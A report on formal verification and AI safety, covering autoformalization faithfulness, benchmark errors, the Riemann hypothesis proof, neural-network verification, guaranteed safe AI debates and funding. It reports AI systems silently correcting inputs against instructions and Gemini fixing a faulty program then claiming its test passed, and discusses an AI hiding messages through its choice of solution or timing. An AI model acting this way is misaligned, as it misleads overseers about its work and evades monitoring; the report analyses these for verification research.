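*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system with the same tendency, which formalizes students' proofs. Experts found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. The most common cause was a small slip, such as a missing transpose that left two matrices with incompatible sizes. The Lean version couldn't compile with the slip, so the system silently corrected it, despite instructions to preserve students' mistakes. A translator like this might also hide a fault in a safety requirement from the person who wrote it.

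### What each measure of faithfulness misses

Type-checking is the cheapest measure. Lean confirms that the statement is well formed, which catches misused symbols and mismatched types. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example of what it lets through. A standard theorem holds that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum. These two lines differ only in the order of "for all" and "there exists":

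```
∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The top line is the theorem's conclusion, that some point x is at least as high as every other point. The bottom line requires only that each point y has some point at least as high, which is trivially true because y is as high as itself. A version that omits the assumption that the set is nonempty is false, because the empty set is compact and has no points. Lean type-checks all three versions. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of a leading system's translations changed the meaning in some way.

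If a trusted Lean version already exists, a prover can try to show that the new version and the trusted one imply each other. That isn't enough, because any two true statements imply each other. For example, one can "deduce" that 2 + 2 = 4 from Fermat's Last Theorem by ignoring the theorem. BEq, an equivalence test that Zhang and colleagues adapted, therefore requires each proof to use the statement it starts from. They ran it on 183 pairs of accepted translations of the same sentence, and it certified 113 pairs as equivalent. The prover ran out of attempts on the other 70, which doesn't show that those pairs differ. The method can't help with a requirement that nobody has formalized before.

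In back-translation, an AI system turns the Lean statement back into prose so that a person or a model can compare it with the original. According to *FormalRx* (2026), errors can disappear in this step. An AI system that recognizes a garbled version of a famous theorem may write out the correct theorem instead.

Zhang and colleagues used AI judges, accepting a translation only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample of 59 translations by Harmonic's Aristotle, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 54 times. The reviewers confirmed about 96% of its acceptances but only 77% of its rejections, so it errs mostly by rejecting good translations. AI judges, like Lean's kernels, don't make their mistakes independently, and requiring two judges added little, since Gemini accepted 98.7% of what GPT-5.2 accepted.

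Human reviewers also have trouble with this check. On that sample, pairs of them agreed between 76% and 91% of the time. One item, from the GPT-5.2 agent, formalized a textbook result that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean statement is false because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition but doesn't contain the identity. The three reviewers scored the item 10, 5 and 2.

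The table shows how far the error rate depends on the system. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for the two newest models.

| System | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Rejections that were real translation errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

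More than a quarter of the agent's statements that compiled were wrong. The newest models did far better without any tools, but the evidence for them is weaker. People reviewed every rejection of the agent's statements, while AI systems, including Claude Opus 5.5, reviewed the rejections in the other rows. The AI review misses about one error in six. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted from the newest models, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

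As translators improve, the judges become the weak point because a larger share of the translations they reject are good. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 340, of which 270 are bad. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 108, of which nine are bad. A person who reads all 108 will find few bad translations and may stop reading carefully.

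Small error rates also add up, because a specification can depend on dozens of definitions. If each of 50 definitions had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 50 were right would be only about 36%.

### Misstated theorems in benchmarks

Researchers grade AI provers on collections of formal statements, many of which AI systems translated from informal mathematics. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five of these collections with automatic checkers. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings across 13 published versions containing about 10,000 problems. In 398 cases they proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample. These figures aren't an error rate, because several versions contain the same problems and many warnings are harmless.

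Many faults came from Lean's conventions for natural numbers and division. In Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers, and 2/0 is 0. A formula that is correct on paper can therefore change meaning when a translator chooses the wrong type or leaves out the condition that a divisor isn't zero.

One statement in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, defined N as the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number was a period. But 0 always counts as a period, because every sequence repeats after zero steps, so the requirement was contradictory and a prover could derive anything from it. In a ProverBench problem, the original prose was wrong. Its formula for the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy had two variables swapped, so a faithful translation would also have been false.

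Even auditors find it hard to decide what counts as a fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a theorem from linear algebra whose Lean version leaves out a condition they consider essential, that the space is finite-dimensional. But the result holds in every dimension given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, so the Lean version is true and more general than the textbook's.

Misstated problems can make a prover's score too low or too high. The auditors corrected 20 faulty problems and tried two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Statements that are weaker than intended raise scores instead, and when researchers strengthened such statements in another benchmark, the provers' scores fell. About half of the human-written specifications in the software benchmark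 CLEVER also turned out to be arguably wrong.

The auditors also used AI models to look for errors that the automatic checkers couldn't detect. On a set of 92 problems, many with known faults, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but about three out of four of its alarms were false. An expert can use a model like this to find possible errors, but still has to judge whether each one is real.

The AI for Math Fund helped pay for this audit through its MathBench project. The fund also made a grant for work at EPFL on better autoformalization tools, and the audit helps people find the mistakes such tools make.

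### Erdős problems and the Riemann hypothesis

Claimed discoveries by AI systems have had the same problem. In November 2025 Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a website that collects Paul Erdős's open questions. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked Lean users whether this was a big deal, and Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct. Aristotle had proved a weaker version that followed from a known result. Erdős was partly responsible, because he had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two. Such ambiguities are common enough that Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, had to work out the most sensible version of some problems, according to Quanta Magazine.

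AI provers helped expose other misstatements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention a missing condition in problem 56. In problem 480, someone had written that m isn't zero instead of that n isn't zero.

Boris Alexeev, who used Aristotle on problem 124, had already used it on problem 367. He formalized the earlier problem's final statement by hand to guard against AI exploits, according to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025) started a debate among Lean users in December. In that debate, Alexeev called misformalization the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat.

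Jason Rute wanted the community to agree on what someone must show when claiming a Lean proof of an open problem. He proposed, among other things, writing "challenge files", the trusted statements that comparator needs, for many open problems in advance. Joseph Myers pointed out that this requires more definitions in Mathlib. Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures had over 4,000 lines of supporting Lean code that were not in Mathlib. Yaël Dillies replied that DeepMind was more or less paying for work to move that material into Mathlib.

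A much larger test came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, open since 1859, is a claim about where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* (2026), he published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper and conceded that the code was "full of garbage" but compiled.

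Nobody had to read those lines to find out what they proved, because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll had written it as part of a larger project, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). They had also proved well-known facts about the zeta function, such as ζ(2) = π²/6, and a mistake in the function's definition would probably have made some of these proofs impossible. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also tested whether he could derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified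 both the statement and the proof within a day.

In the 2025 debate, Timothy Chow warned that checking whether a formal statement says what was meant is not easy even for famous conjectures. He wrote that it is much harder for an average referee to confirm that an obscure lemma in a preprint matches its Lean version, even when the author is honest. He suggested setting that harder problem aside for the time being.

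### From theorems to safety requirements

A safety requirement is more like Chow's obscure lemma than the Riemann hypothesis, because few people will have read the formal version and there is no earlier one to compare it with.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs*, a January 2026 LessWrong essay by experienced proof engineers, explains how a proof about software can fail to establish what was meant. Someone who wants to verify Python code in Lean must first represent it there, and might prove that the representation behaves like the original only by assuming that the program always finishes. That assumption can make the proof useless. An AI system may also replace the program with a simpler one. The engineers gave an early version of Gemini a deliberately faulty sorting program and asked it to write a test. Gemini corrected the program while writing the test, then reported that the test had passed.

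In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Jones (2026) warned safety engineers about the same habit. He prefers models that show their reasoning, because he can see how they interpreted his question.

The essay also describes a trade-off between how much a formal statement covers and how easy it is to review. A proof about a nuclear reactor's controller might have to describe how the reactor's temperature changes. Including more of this makes the statement longer, and someone then has to review it as carefully as they would have reviewed the program. One remedy is to run the original software and its formal version on the same inputs and compare the results, as one of the essay's authors did for GossipSub, a networking protocol. A commenter suggested writing the software in Lean from the start, which removes one translation. But lean-zip was written that way, and it still crashed on a malformed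 file because nobody had written a specification for that part.

Narrow requirements can be manageable to get right. For example, a hospital pump may be required never to deliver more than a drug's maximum daily dose. A pump that delivers nothing meets this requirement, just as addition met the specification for a maximum. The engineer can fix this by adding a minimum dose, and doctors have published figures for both limits.

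Anyone who formalizes the requirement "the AI system must not harm anyone" has to decide whether failing to warn someone counts as harm, how to treat a medicine that helps a thousand people and injures one, and how far into the future to look. Mathematicians could test the definition of the zeta function against facts that everyone accepted. The nearest equivalent for harm would be a list of cases in which people agree that harm occurred. Testing a definition against that list would catch crude mistakes, but people disagree about many cases, and a capable system may create situations that aren't on the list.

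The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the safety research organization FAR.AI, sees a substantial difficulty in each step from what people want to a specification, from the specification to a program, and from the program to what happens in reality. A theorem about the zeta function has no equivalent of the last step.

Skill in formalizing mathematics will therefore probably carry over only partly to formalizing safety rules. A system that can translate a precise mathematical sentence can probably also translate a precise safety rule, but making the rule precise is most of the work. Skill in proving transfers even less reliably. In Zhang and colleagues' test, judges accepted at most 6.2% of the translations by either of two specialized theorem provers, against about 20% of those by GPT-5.2 without tools. The provers often ignored the instructions and tried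 to write a proof.

### Can AI help people write specifications?

The essay, written by people who work on verified software for AI security, is more hopeful than its title suggests. It argues that the most promising way forward is to help people work out what they want and check that a specification captures it, and that AI has so far contributed much less to this than it could. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) identifies the cost of writing specifications as the fundamental constraint on the use of formal verification, so even partial help would be valuable.

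*Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that conditions AI models wrote for programs' results caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from large Java projects. These included some that an older automatic tool had missed. GPT-4 wrote better conditions than GPT-3.5, and today's models are far stronger than either. The paper also suggests that one well-chosen rule that must hold throughout an object's life can replace hundreds of rules about individual functions, which makes human review practical.

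Later evidence is less encouraging. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes tests in which AI models received a written requirement and a program that was sometimes wrong. When the program was wrong, the models often wrote specifications that were weak or repeated its mistake. Better prompting didn't fully solve this. The formal specifications were also worse at detecting mismatches between program and requirement than HoarePrompt, a method that doesn't use formal specifications. A team that wants an independent check should therefore probably hide the program from the AI system that drafts the specification.

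AI provers may be more useful for finding flaws in specifications than for drafting them. A person can give a prover a draft specification for a function that returns the larger of two numbers, then ask for the strangest function that meets it. The prover might return addition, and a non-expert can judge "3 and 5 give 8" much more easily than a line of logic. Aristotle has already done something similar by accident, with the Erdős problems and with faulty specifications in the VERINA benchmark. Better mathematical provers would help directly because they would find more loopholes. They would still miss a requirement that nobody had thought to include, since someone has to recognize that an answer is wrong.

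In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) would similarly have the verifier check the answer and a person check the question. He suspects that people may be unable to delegate deciding what to ask. One commenter on the LessWrong essay already works this way, writing the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible so that any mistakes in them are accidental.

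## Can proofs give guarantees about an AI system and its effects in the world?

A safety proof can cover the code or designs an AI system produces, the trained network inside the system, or what happens in the world when the system acts. AI provers already handle a good deal of code. Networks and real-world effects are harder because modern networks are enormous and nobody can write down a complete description of the world.

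### Checking what an AI produces

Checking an AI system's output doesn't require understanding the network behind it. Steve Omohundro defended this kind of check, which he calls a gatekeeper, in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by Nora Ammann, who co-authored the guaranteed safe AI paper. Like proof-carrying code, a gatekeeper accepts only solutions that come with a valid proof, however the AI system found them.

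Better provers help directly here by widening the range of solutions that can come with a proof. For software, the remaining risks are missing specifications and unverified code that the verified code relies on, both of which affected lean-zip.

A valid solution could also carry a hidden message. If 1,024 programs meet a specification, an AI system can send ten bits, perhaps to another AI, by choosing among them. Ammann proposes requiring a second proof that the solution is the only one possible. The system then controls at most one bit, because it can only answer or decline. Most software specifications allow many programs, so she also suggests a looser rule that limits how much information the choice can carry. One commenter pointed out that the time an AI takes to answer could carry a message too.

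### How to prove something about a neural network

A typical claim about a trained network is that an image classifier will give the same answer if no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of the brightness range. There are far too many altered images to test, so a verifier calculates limits on the network's output that hold for all of them.

For example, a tiny network takes an input x between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Another outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the claim to prove is that the total never exceeds 1.5.

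- **Simple limits.** Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so the total is at most 2. This doesn't prove the claim. It is too pessimistic because the two units can't both reach 1 for the same x.
- **Splitting.** If x is negative or zero, the first unit outputs 0 and the total is at most 1. If x is positive, the second unit outputs 0 and the total is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the claim is true.
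- **Limits that depend on x.** The first unit never exceeds (x + 1)/2 and the second never exceeds (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these limits, x cancels out and the total is at most 1, with no need to split.

The best current tools combine the last two methods, which are called branch-and-bound and linear bound propagation. Splitting alone soon takes too much computation, since 30 units that could each be on or off can produce over a billion cases. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually designed never to prove a false claim, even though they will fail to prove some true ones.

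### The 2026 competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on five groups of networks.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Cases | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
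| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Two image classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| One image classifier for TinyImageNet, a similar set | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| VGGNet16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

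The methods have improved a lot. The first attempts to verify ACAS Xu took between seconds and days per case, and some never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 cases, taking less than two minutes per case.

A network's size only partly determines how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition, and the claims to be proved about it cover anything from a change to a single pixel to small changes across all 150,528 input values. The competition's vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, have only two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. They are still much harder to verify, because transformers, the type of network used in language models, contain more complicated operations.

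Another tool, ACT, reported that it had proved all 200 transformer cases. The benchmark's designers had removed images with known counterexamples, so a false report of a proof would be hard to detect. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks for wrong or unsupported answers, which is a reason to doubt its perfect score.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but stronger guarantees have come with lower accuracy. Two networks trained to withstand pixel changes of 2/255 classify about 84% of images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN can prove that 60–66% of images are still classified correctly under those changes. For changes of 8/255, the figures are about 58% and 35%.

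Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the main track. Many of the tools also reason about exact numbers, while computers round. The organizers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every claim that a property holds. Proof assistants could help a great deal by checking these proofs, much as Lean already checks certificates from an outside solver for `bv_decide`.

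AI has also helped people build verification tools. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the competition, with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and received no penalties in the main track. This reflects skill in programming more than in proving theorems, and the tool uses conventional numerical methods. Better mathematical provers could find new ways to tighten the limits, but the competition doesn't test this.

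### Language models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies similar methods to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, to certify that its most likely next word stays the same when the numbers that encode a text change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 sample texts. An earlier version certified 27, but some of its certificates were wrong. Raising a safety factor from 1.5 to 2 removed the errors in the tests. The adjustment is sensible, but success on a sample doesn't give the kind of assurance that Lean's kernel does.

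Each certificate also covers only a tiny region around one text. GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may need to try every text to prove a claim about all of them. It recommends proving claims about texts that follow a formal pattern, because a verifier can analyse these as a group. It advises against training a model so that its output can change only gradually as its input changes, because this would weaken the sharp shifts of attention that many tasks require.

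OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than 1,200 times as many as VGGNet16, and developers now rarely publish the size of their leading models. The claims people care about, such as "the model never helps anyone build a weapon," are also harder to write as formulas than "the label stays the same."

Both sides of the debate generally agree that direct proofs about large neural networks are impractical. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds called the weights of large models "completely intractable to reason about". Ammann largely agrees, but replies that guaranteed safe AI doesn't need such proofs because it checks the networks' outputs against a model of the world. Omohundro accepts that verifying transformers directly probably isn't practical, which is why he wants gatekeepers.

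### Compact proofs

Researchers have also tried to shorten proofs about a network by first understanding how it works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this approach on small transformers that read a list of numbers and return the largest.

Suppose the list has four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible lists would establish its exact accuracy. With 20 numbers, there would be about 10³⁶ lists. Now suppose researchers discover that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it. In a simplified version of the proof, they could check how much more attention it gives the larger number in each of 4,096 pairs, then derive a minimum accuracy for all lists.

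The proof holds even if the researchers' explanation of the network is wrong, but the guaranteed accuracy will then probably be too low to be useful. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since an accurate and simple explanation gives a tighter guarantee with less calculation.

The main obstacle is the part of the network that nobody can explain. Suppose ten unexplained components can each move the result by up to 0.3 in either direction, and the right answer leads by 2. Their effects will often cancel out, but a proof has to allow for all ten pushing the wrong way. That would move the result by 3, more than the lead, so the proof fails. The 2024 work identifies the accumulation of such unexplained errors as a key problem and suggests that estimates of typical behaviour might replace worst-case guarantees.

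A proof about one-layer networks that lack components ordinary transformers use is still far from a proof about a commercial model. AI provers could write the final argument, but someone first has to work out how the network does its task. A tool that explains networks would probably help more than a better prover.

### The physical world

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification is one of the two critiques that Ammann considered most substantive. Dickson's main objection is that a proof applies to a mathematical description, which can differ from the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to check software in its landing system. They didn't prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a short circuit wouldn't disable the computer.

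He also objects that a detailed prediction requires detailed data about the starting conditions. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2024 Google scientists mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain, roughly a millionth of the whole, and needed 1.4 petabytes to store the map. Nobody can collect that much data about every person an AI system might affect.

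Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, engineers may know that a machine will stay below 50 degrees without knowing its temperature at any given moment. She proposes using sound overapproximations, which are models that allow for everything that can happen, even if they also allow for some things that can't.

Suppose an AI system controls the heater in a tank that must never exceed 100 degrees. Engineers are confident that the tank warms by at most 4 degrees a minute while the heater is on, and by at most 2 more degrees after it goes off. Once a minute, a simple program reads the temperature. At 94 degrees or below, the AI system keeps control. Above 94, a backup controller turns the heater off. The AI system can never heat the tank past 98 degrees, and leftover heat can add at most 2, so the tank stays within the limit. The proof holds whatever the AI system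 does with the heater, and nobody has to analyse its network. Ammann describes a more general form of this design, called the black-box simplex architecture.

The proof's guarantee fails if the engineers are wrong about the 4 degrees. If a fault makes the tank warm by 7 degrees in a minute, the temperature can go from 94 to 101. Ammann therefore wants a monitor that compares the real system with the model. If the fault began at 90 degrees, the monitor would detect the rise at 97, and the backup could keep the tank below 100, but if it began at 94, the warning would come too late.

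A guarantee and a monitor can both be useful, although a critic in the comments, who thought monitoring an excellent idea, said it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". In the tank example, the proof establishes what follows from the 4-degree limit, and the monitor checks whether that limit holds.

The same critic is more convincing in doubting that models can be both sound and useful in complicated settings. If the engineers could promise only that the tank warms by at most 40 degrees a minute, the AI system would have to give up control above 58 degrees. The guarantee would still be valid, but the tank might be useless.

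Dickson also expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann replies that operators can verify a system for a short time, then either verify it again or switch to a safe mode. Repeated verification helps only if operators learn something in between. A model that is wrong once in 1,000 steps supports a guarantee of about 99% for ten steps. Renewing that guarantee 100 times lowers it to the 37% calculated earlier for 1,000 steps, unless the monitor catches errors as the system runs.

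An AI prover would help very little with the proof about the tank, which is simple arithmetic. It could help greatly with a power grid, where thousands of connected parts might require a very long proof. In both cases, the limits in the model have to come from measurement and engineering knowledge.

### Drones, aircraft and a table-tennis robot

Ladner and colleagues' competition included small neural controllers for modelled physical systems. One benchmark tests whether a controller will steer a drone to a stable position. It uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy. If this quantity keeps falling from every state in a region, the drone settles. The top two tools resolved all 80 cases, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12.

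These proofs rest on strong assumptions. The drone moves in only two dimensions, and a small trained neural network approximates its physics. The proofs don't cover the difference between that network and a real drone. The results for ACAS Xu are narrower still, because they cover only the advice its network gives. Proving that two aircraft won't collide would also require a model of the aircraft and of how pilots respond.

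None of these proofs came from an AI prover, but they support Ammann's claim that people can verify controllers for narrow, well-understood systems, as long as the model is close enough to reality.

She also cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned entirely in simulation. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to model, and the team approximated it with three extra springs. That was good enough to beat most people, but the approximation has no proven limit on its error, and a safety guarantee would need to account for every miss.

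### Viruses and people

Dickson doubts that anyone can prove a DNA synthesis machine safe, because predicting exactly what a new virus would do requires simulating the whole human body. Ammann answers that a safety proof needs much less. To show that a virus can't infect a person, she would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether any pair could let the virus in. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, a tradeoff she accepts.

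The critics have the stronger argument. Ammann's check would need a trustworthy model of how proteins interact, and Hatfield-Dodds said the science required was like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He pointed out that nobody knows what around 40% of human RNA does. A DNA sequence can also be dangerous without encoding a virus, for example if it encodes a toxin. Ammann herself says the full plan is too hard for current capabilities.

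Omohundro suggests a more practical approach, in which a biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences and engineers would prove that the machine makes nothing else. This turns a question about biology into one about software and hardware, where proofs work much better. However, researchers would have to wait for approval before making anything new.

Even then, a buyer needs to know that the actual machine matches the one described in the proof, without a hidden back door or a manufacturing fault. Ammann suggests linking the proof to the machine with cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware. Dickson is right that someone would still have to trust, or inspect, the hardware.

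Guarantees about human behaviour are even harder to give. Dickson doesn't expect a chatbot that is proven never to misinform anyone, and Ammann agrees that her approach doesn't suit chatbots. It also doesn't suit problems that depend on what particular people do. An electricity company can set reliable limits on how much power a million households will use this evening, but nobody can do that for how one person will react to a message.

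When a commenter asked how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, another suggested assuming that people are safe if they receive fewer than a certain number of bits from an AI system. Together with Ammann's one-bit answers, this would limit how often people could consult the system. The second commenter admitted that nobody knows what the safe number is.

### How much would narrow guarantees achieve?

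Critics sometimes claim too much as well. Dickson described advocates as expecting proofs that failure is impossible. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a 0% failure rate, because their specifications can include probabilities. Dickson's description better fits Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper, since they wanted drones and DNA synthesizers to work only with a proof of safety.

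The most damaging criticism concerns scope. The critic who praised monitoring but doubted the guarantees complained that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing that their approach is feasible, but current and near-future AI in general when arguing that it is important. A proof about a tank or a drone does not control a general-purpose AI system that can write code, send messages and persuade people. Ammann argues that many narrow guarantees could add up, because verified software, power grids and water supplies would leave a dangerous AI or a malicious person with fewer ways to cause a disaster. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety itself.

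Ammann's position is reasonable if the goal is to make society harder to attack. It is a much weaker plan for controlling the most capable AI systems, because people mostly want to use those systems in open-ended ways. She describes her proposal as a way to contain them while still getting useful information from them, and says it doesn't solve the problem of giving them good intentions.

The critic also called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender replied that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA and others were funding projects to test the approach. That was a fair reply at the time, but the paper is now two and a half years old, so its age is no longer much of an excuse.

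Better AI may help with the modelling, which both sides consider harder than the proofs. Dickson expects AI to help with proving theorems but sees little evidence that it will soon help much with models and specifications. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and look for surprising consequences, while human experts check the result. The large formalizations of 2026 strengthen her case, since AI agents can now write millions of lines of formal definitions and proofs. But those agents worked from mathematics that people had already written down. Engineers modelling a power grid would also have to measure how its equipment behaves in a heatwave or when a part fails, and a proof checker can't check whether those measurements are correct.

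## Would the same tools exist without the philanthropic money?

The safety case for formal mathematics depends on grants leading to better provers than would otherwise exist. Funders call the difference a grant makes its additionality. If a tool would have appeared anyway, the grant that paid for it has no additionality and does neither good nor harm through that tool. Since 2024, investors have put far more money than donors into AI that writes proofs, so some grants may have no additionality.

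### Donors' money and investors' money

The AI for Math Fund's $31.5 million and Alex Gerko's $10 million for Lean and Mathlib total $41.5 million. In March 2026 the start-up Axiom raised almost five times as much in a single round led by Menlo Ventures. The table shows this and other recent rounds for companies that sell machine-checked proofs or are developing products based on them.

| Company | Round | Amount | What it offers or plans |
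| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Axiom | Series A, March 2026 | $200 million | Verified mathematics and code |
| Harmonic | Series C, November 2025 | $120 million | Aristotle, its prover |
| Harmonic | Series B | $100 million | Aristotle |
| &Truth | Seed, October 2026 | $70 million | Proofs about code in many programming languages |
| Pramaana Labs | Seed, June 2026 | $27 million | Machine-checked answers on tax, law, healthcare and finance |
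| Sequent | November 2026 | $2.2 million | Proofs that software obeys its safety rules |

These rounds total about $519 million, or 12.5 times the donors' $41.5 million. This comparison slightly overstates the companies' contribution, because they also have to pay for sales staff and may keep much of what they build private, while the fund's winners must publish everything.

Investors are also funding uses beyond mathematics. Axiom raised its money to make AI-written code safe and accurate, according to SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026). In October 2026 Harmonic extended Aristotle to C software and Verilog chip designs, according to CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, said Aristotle recreated some of its reactor control code in four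 hours from a single research paper and a short prompt.

Pramaana Labs (2026) encodes rules such as the US tax code in a formal language. Its system translates a user's question into a formal statement, then returns either a proof of the answer or the rule that the answer breaks. The company says it has never given a "confidently wrong verified answer", but a proof can't show that the system translated the question correctly.

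Some of the investors care about AI safety, so safety-motivated funding for verification no longer has to come as grants. Sequent's backers include Metaplanet, the investment firm of Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first major funding round (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). &Truth said its money came from leaders in AI safety and venture capital but didn't name them (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*). &Truth is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. It is building on Lean and CSLib, the library of formalized computer science, and plans to release its own foundational libraries as open source.

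The large AI companies don't publish what they spend on formal mathematics, but their results suggest a lot of effort. Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, and Google DeepMind announced autonomous proofs of nine Erdős problems in May 2026, according to the Lean FRO's timeline. OpenAI has said it will keep adding Lean versions to the hundreds of results it published in October, according to Exame. Smaller projects have also become cheap. The team that formalized the Poincaré conjecture spent about $25,000 on AI subscriptions and servers, not counting its own time. That is a quarter of the smallest standard grant from the AI for Math Fund.

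Governments also fund this work. The US National Science Foundation supports the institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, which de Moura listed among the milestones of 2025. DARPA runs expMath, a programme to develop AI that can work as a mathematician's co-author. A project that the fund turns down may therefore still get public money.

### Provers came first, and Lean came before them

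The order of events is the best evidence on whether provers would exist without philanthropic money. OpenAI built a Lean prover in 2022. Harmonic, which the Lean FRO calls the first start-up based on Lean, launched in June 2024, and AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard a month later. XTX and Renaissance Philanthropy announced the AI for Math Fund that December and didn't name its first winners until September 2025. By then Carina Hong had founded Axiom. The fund can't have prompted companies to start building provers, and they had strong reasons to continue without it.

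XTX did pay for training data earlier. After Numina won a prize from XTX in 2024, Project Numina says, the firm gave it a further €3 million to help build an open collection of up to a million formal problems and proofs. The grant was meant to cover up to 100,000 of them, or about €30 each if all the money went on formalization. Its stated aims included "general progress in AI reasoning", so XTX was openly paying for AI capability as well as mathematics.

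The grant probably made a real difference to open research, because university teams had little formal data. It seems less likely to have made much difference to the best provers. Google DeepMind had already generated some 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof, though most lacked proofs. Numina later released Kimina-Prover, which did far worse than Anthropic's general-purpose Claude Code when the Aarhus group tested both on small programs.

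The case that philanthropic money made a difference is stronger for Lean itself. The Lean FRO started work in July 2023, nearly a year before Harmonic launched, and every leading Lean prover since then has relied on the software it maintains. Lean would still have existed without the FRO. Microsoft Research had developed it for a decade, and volunteers finished moving Mathlib to Lean 4 the month the FRO was founded, too early for the donors' money to have helped. Convergent Research, the FRO's parent, says its organizations deliver public goods "that would not be produced any other way", which is too strong a claim in this case.

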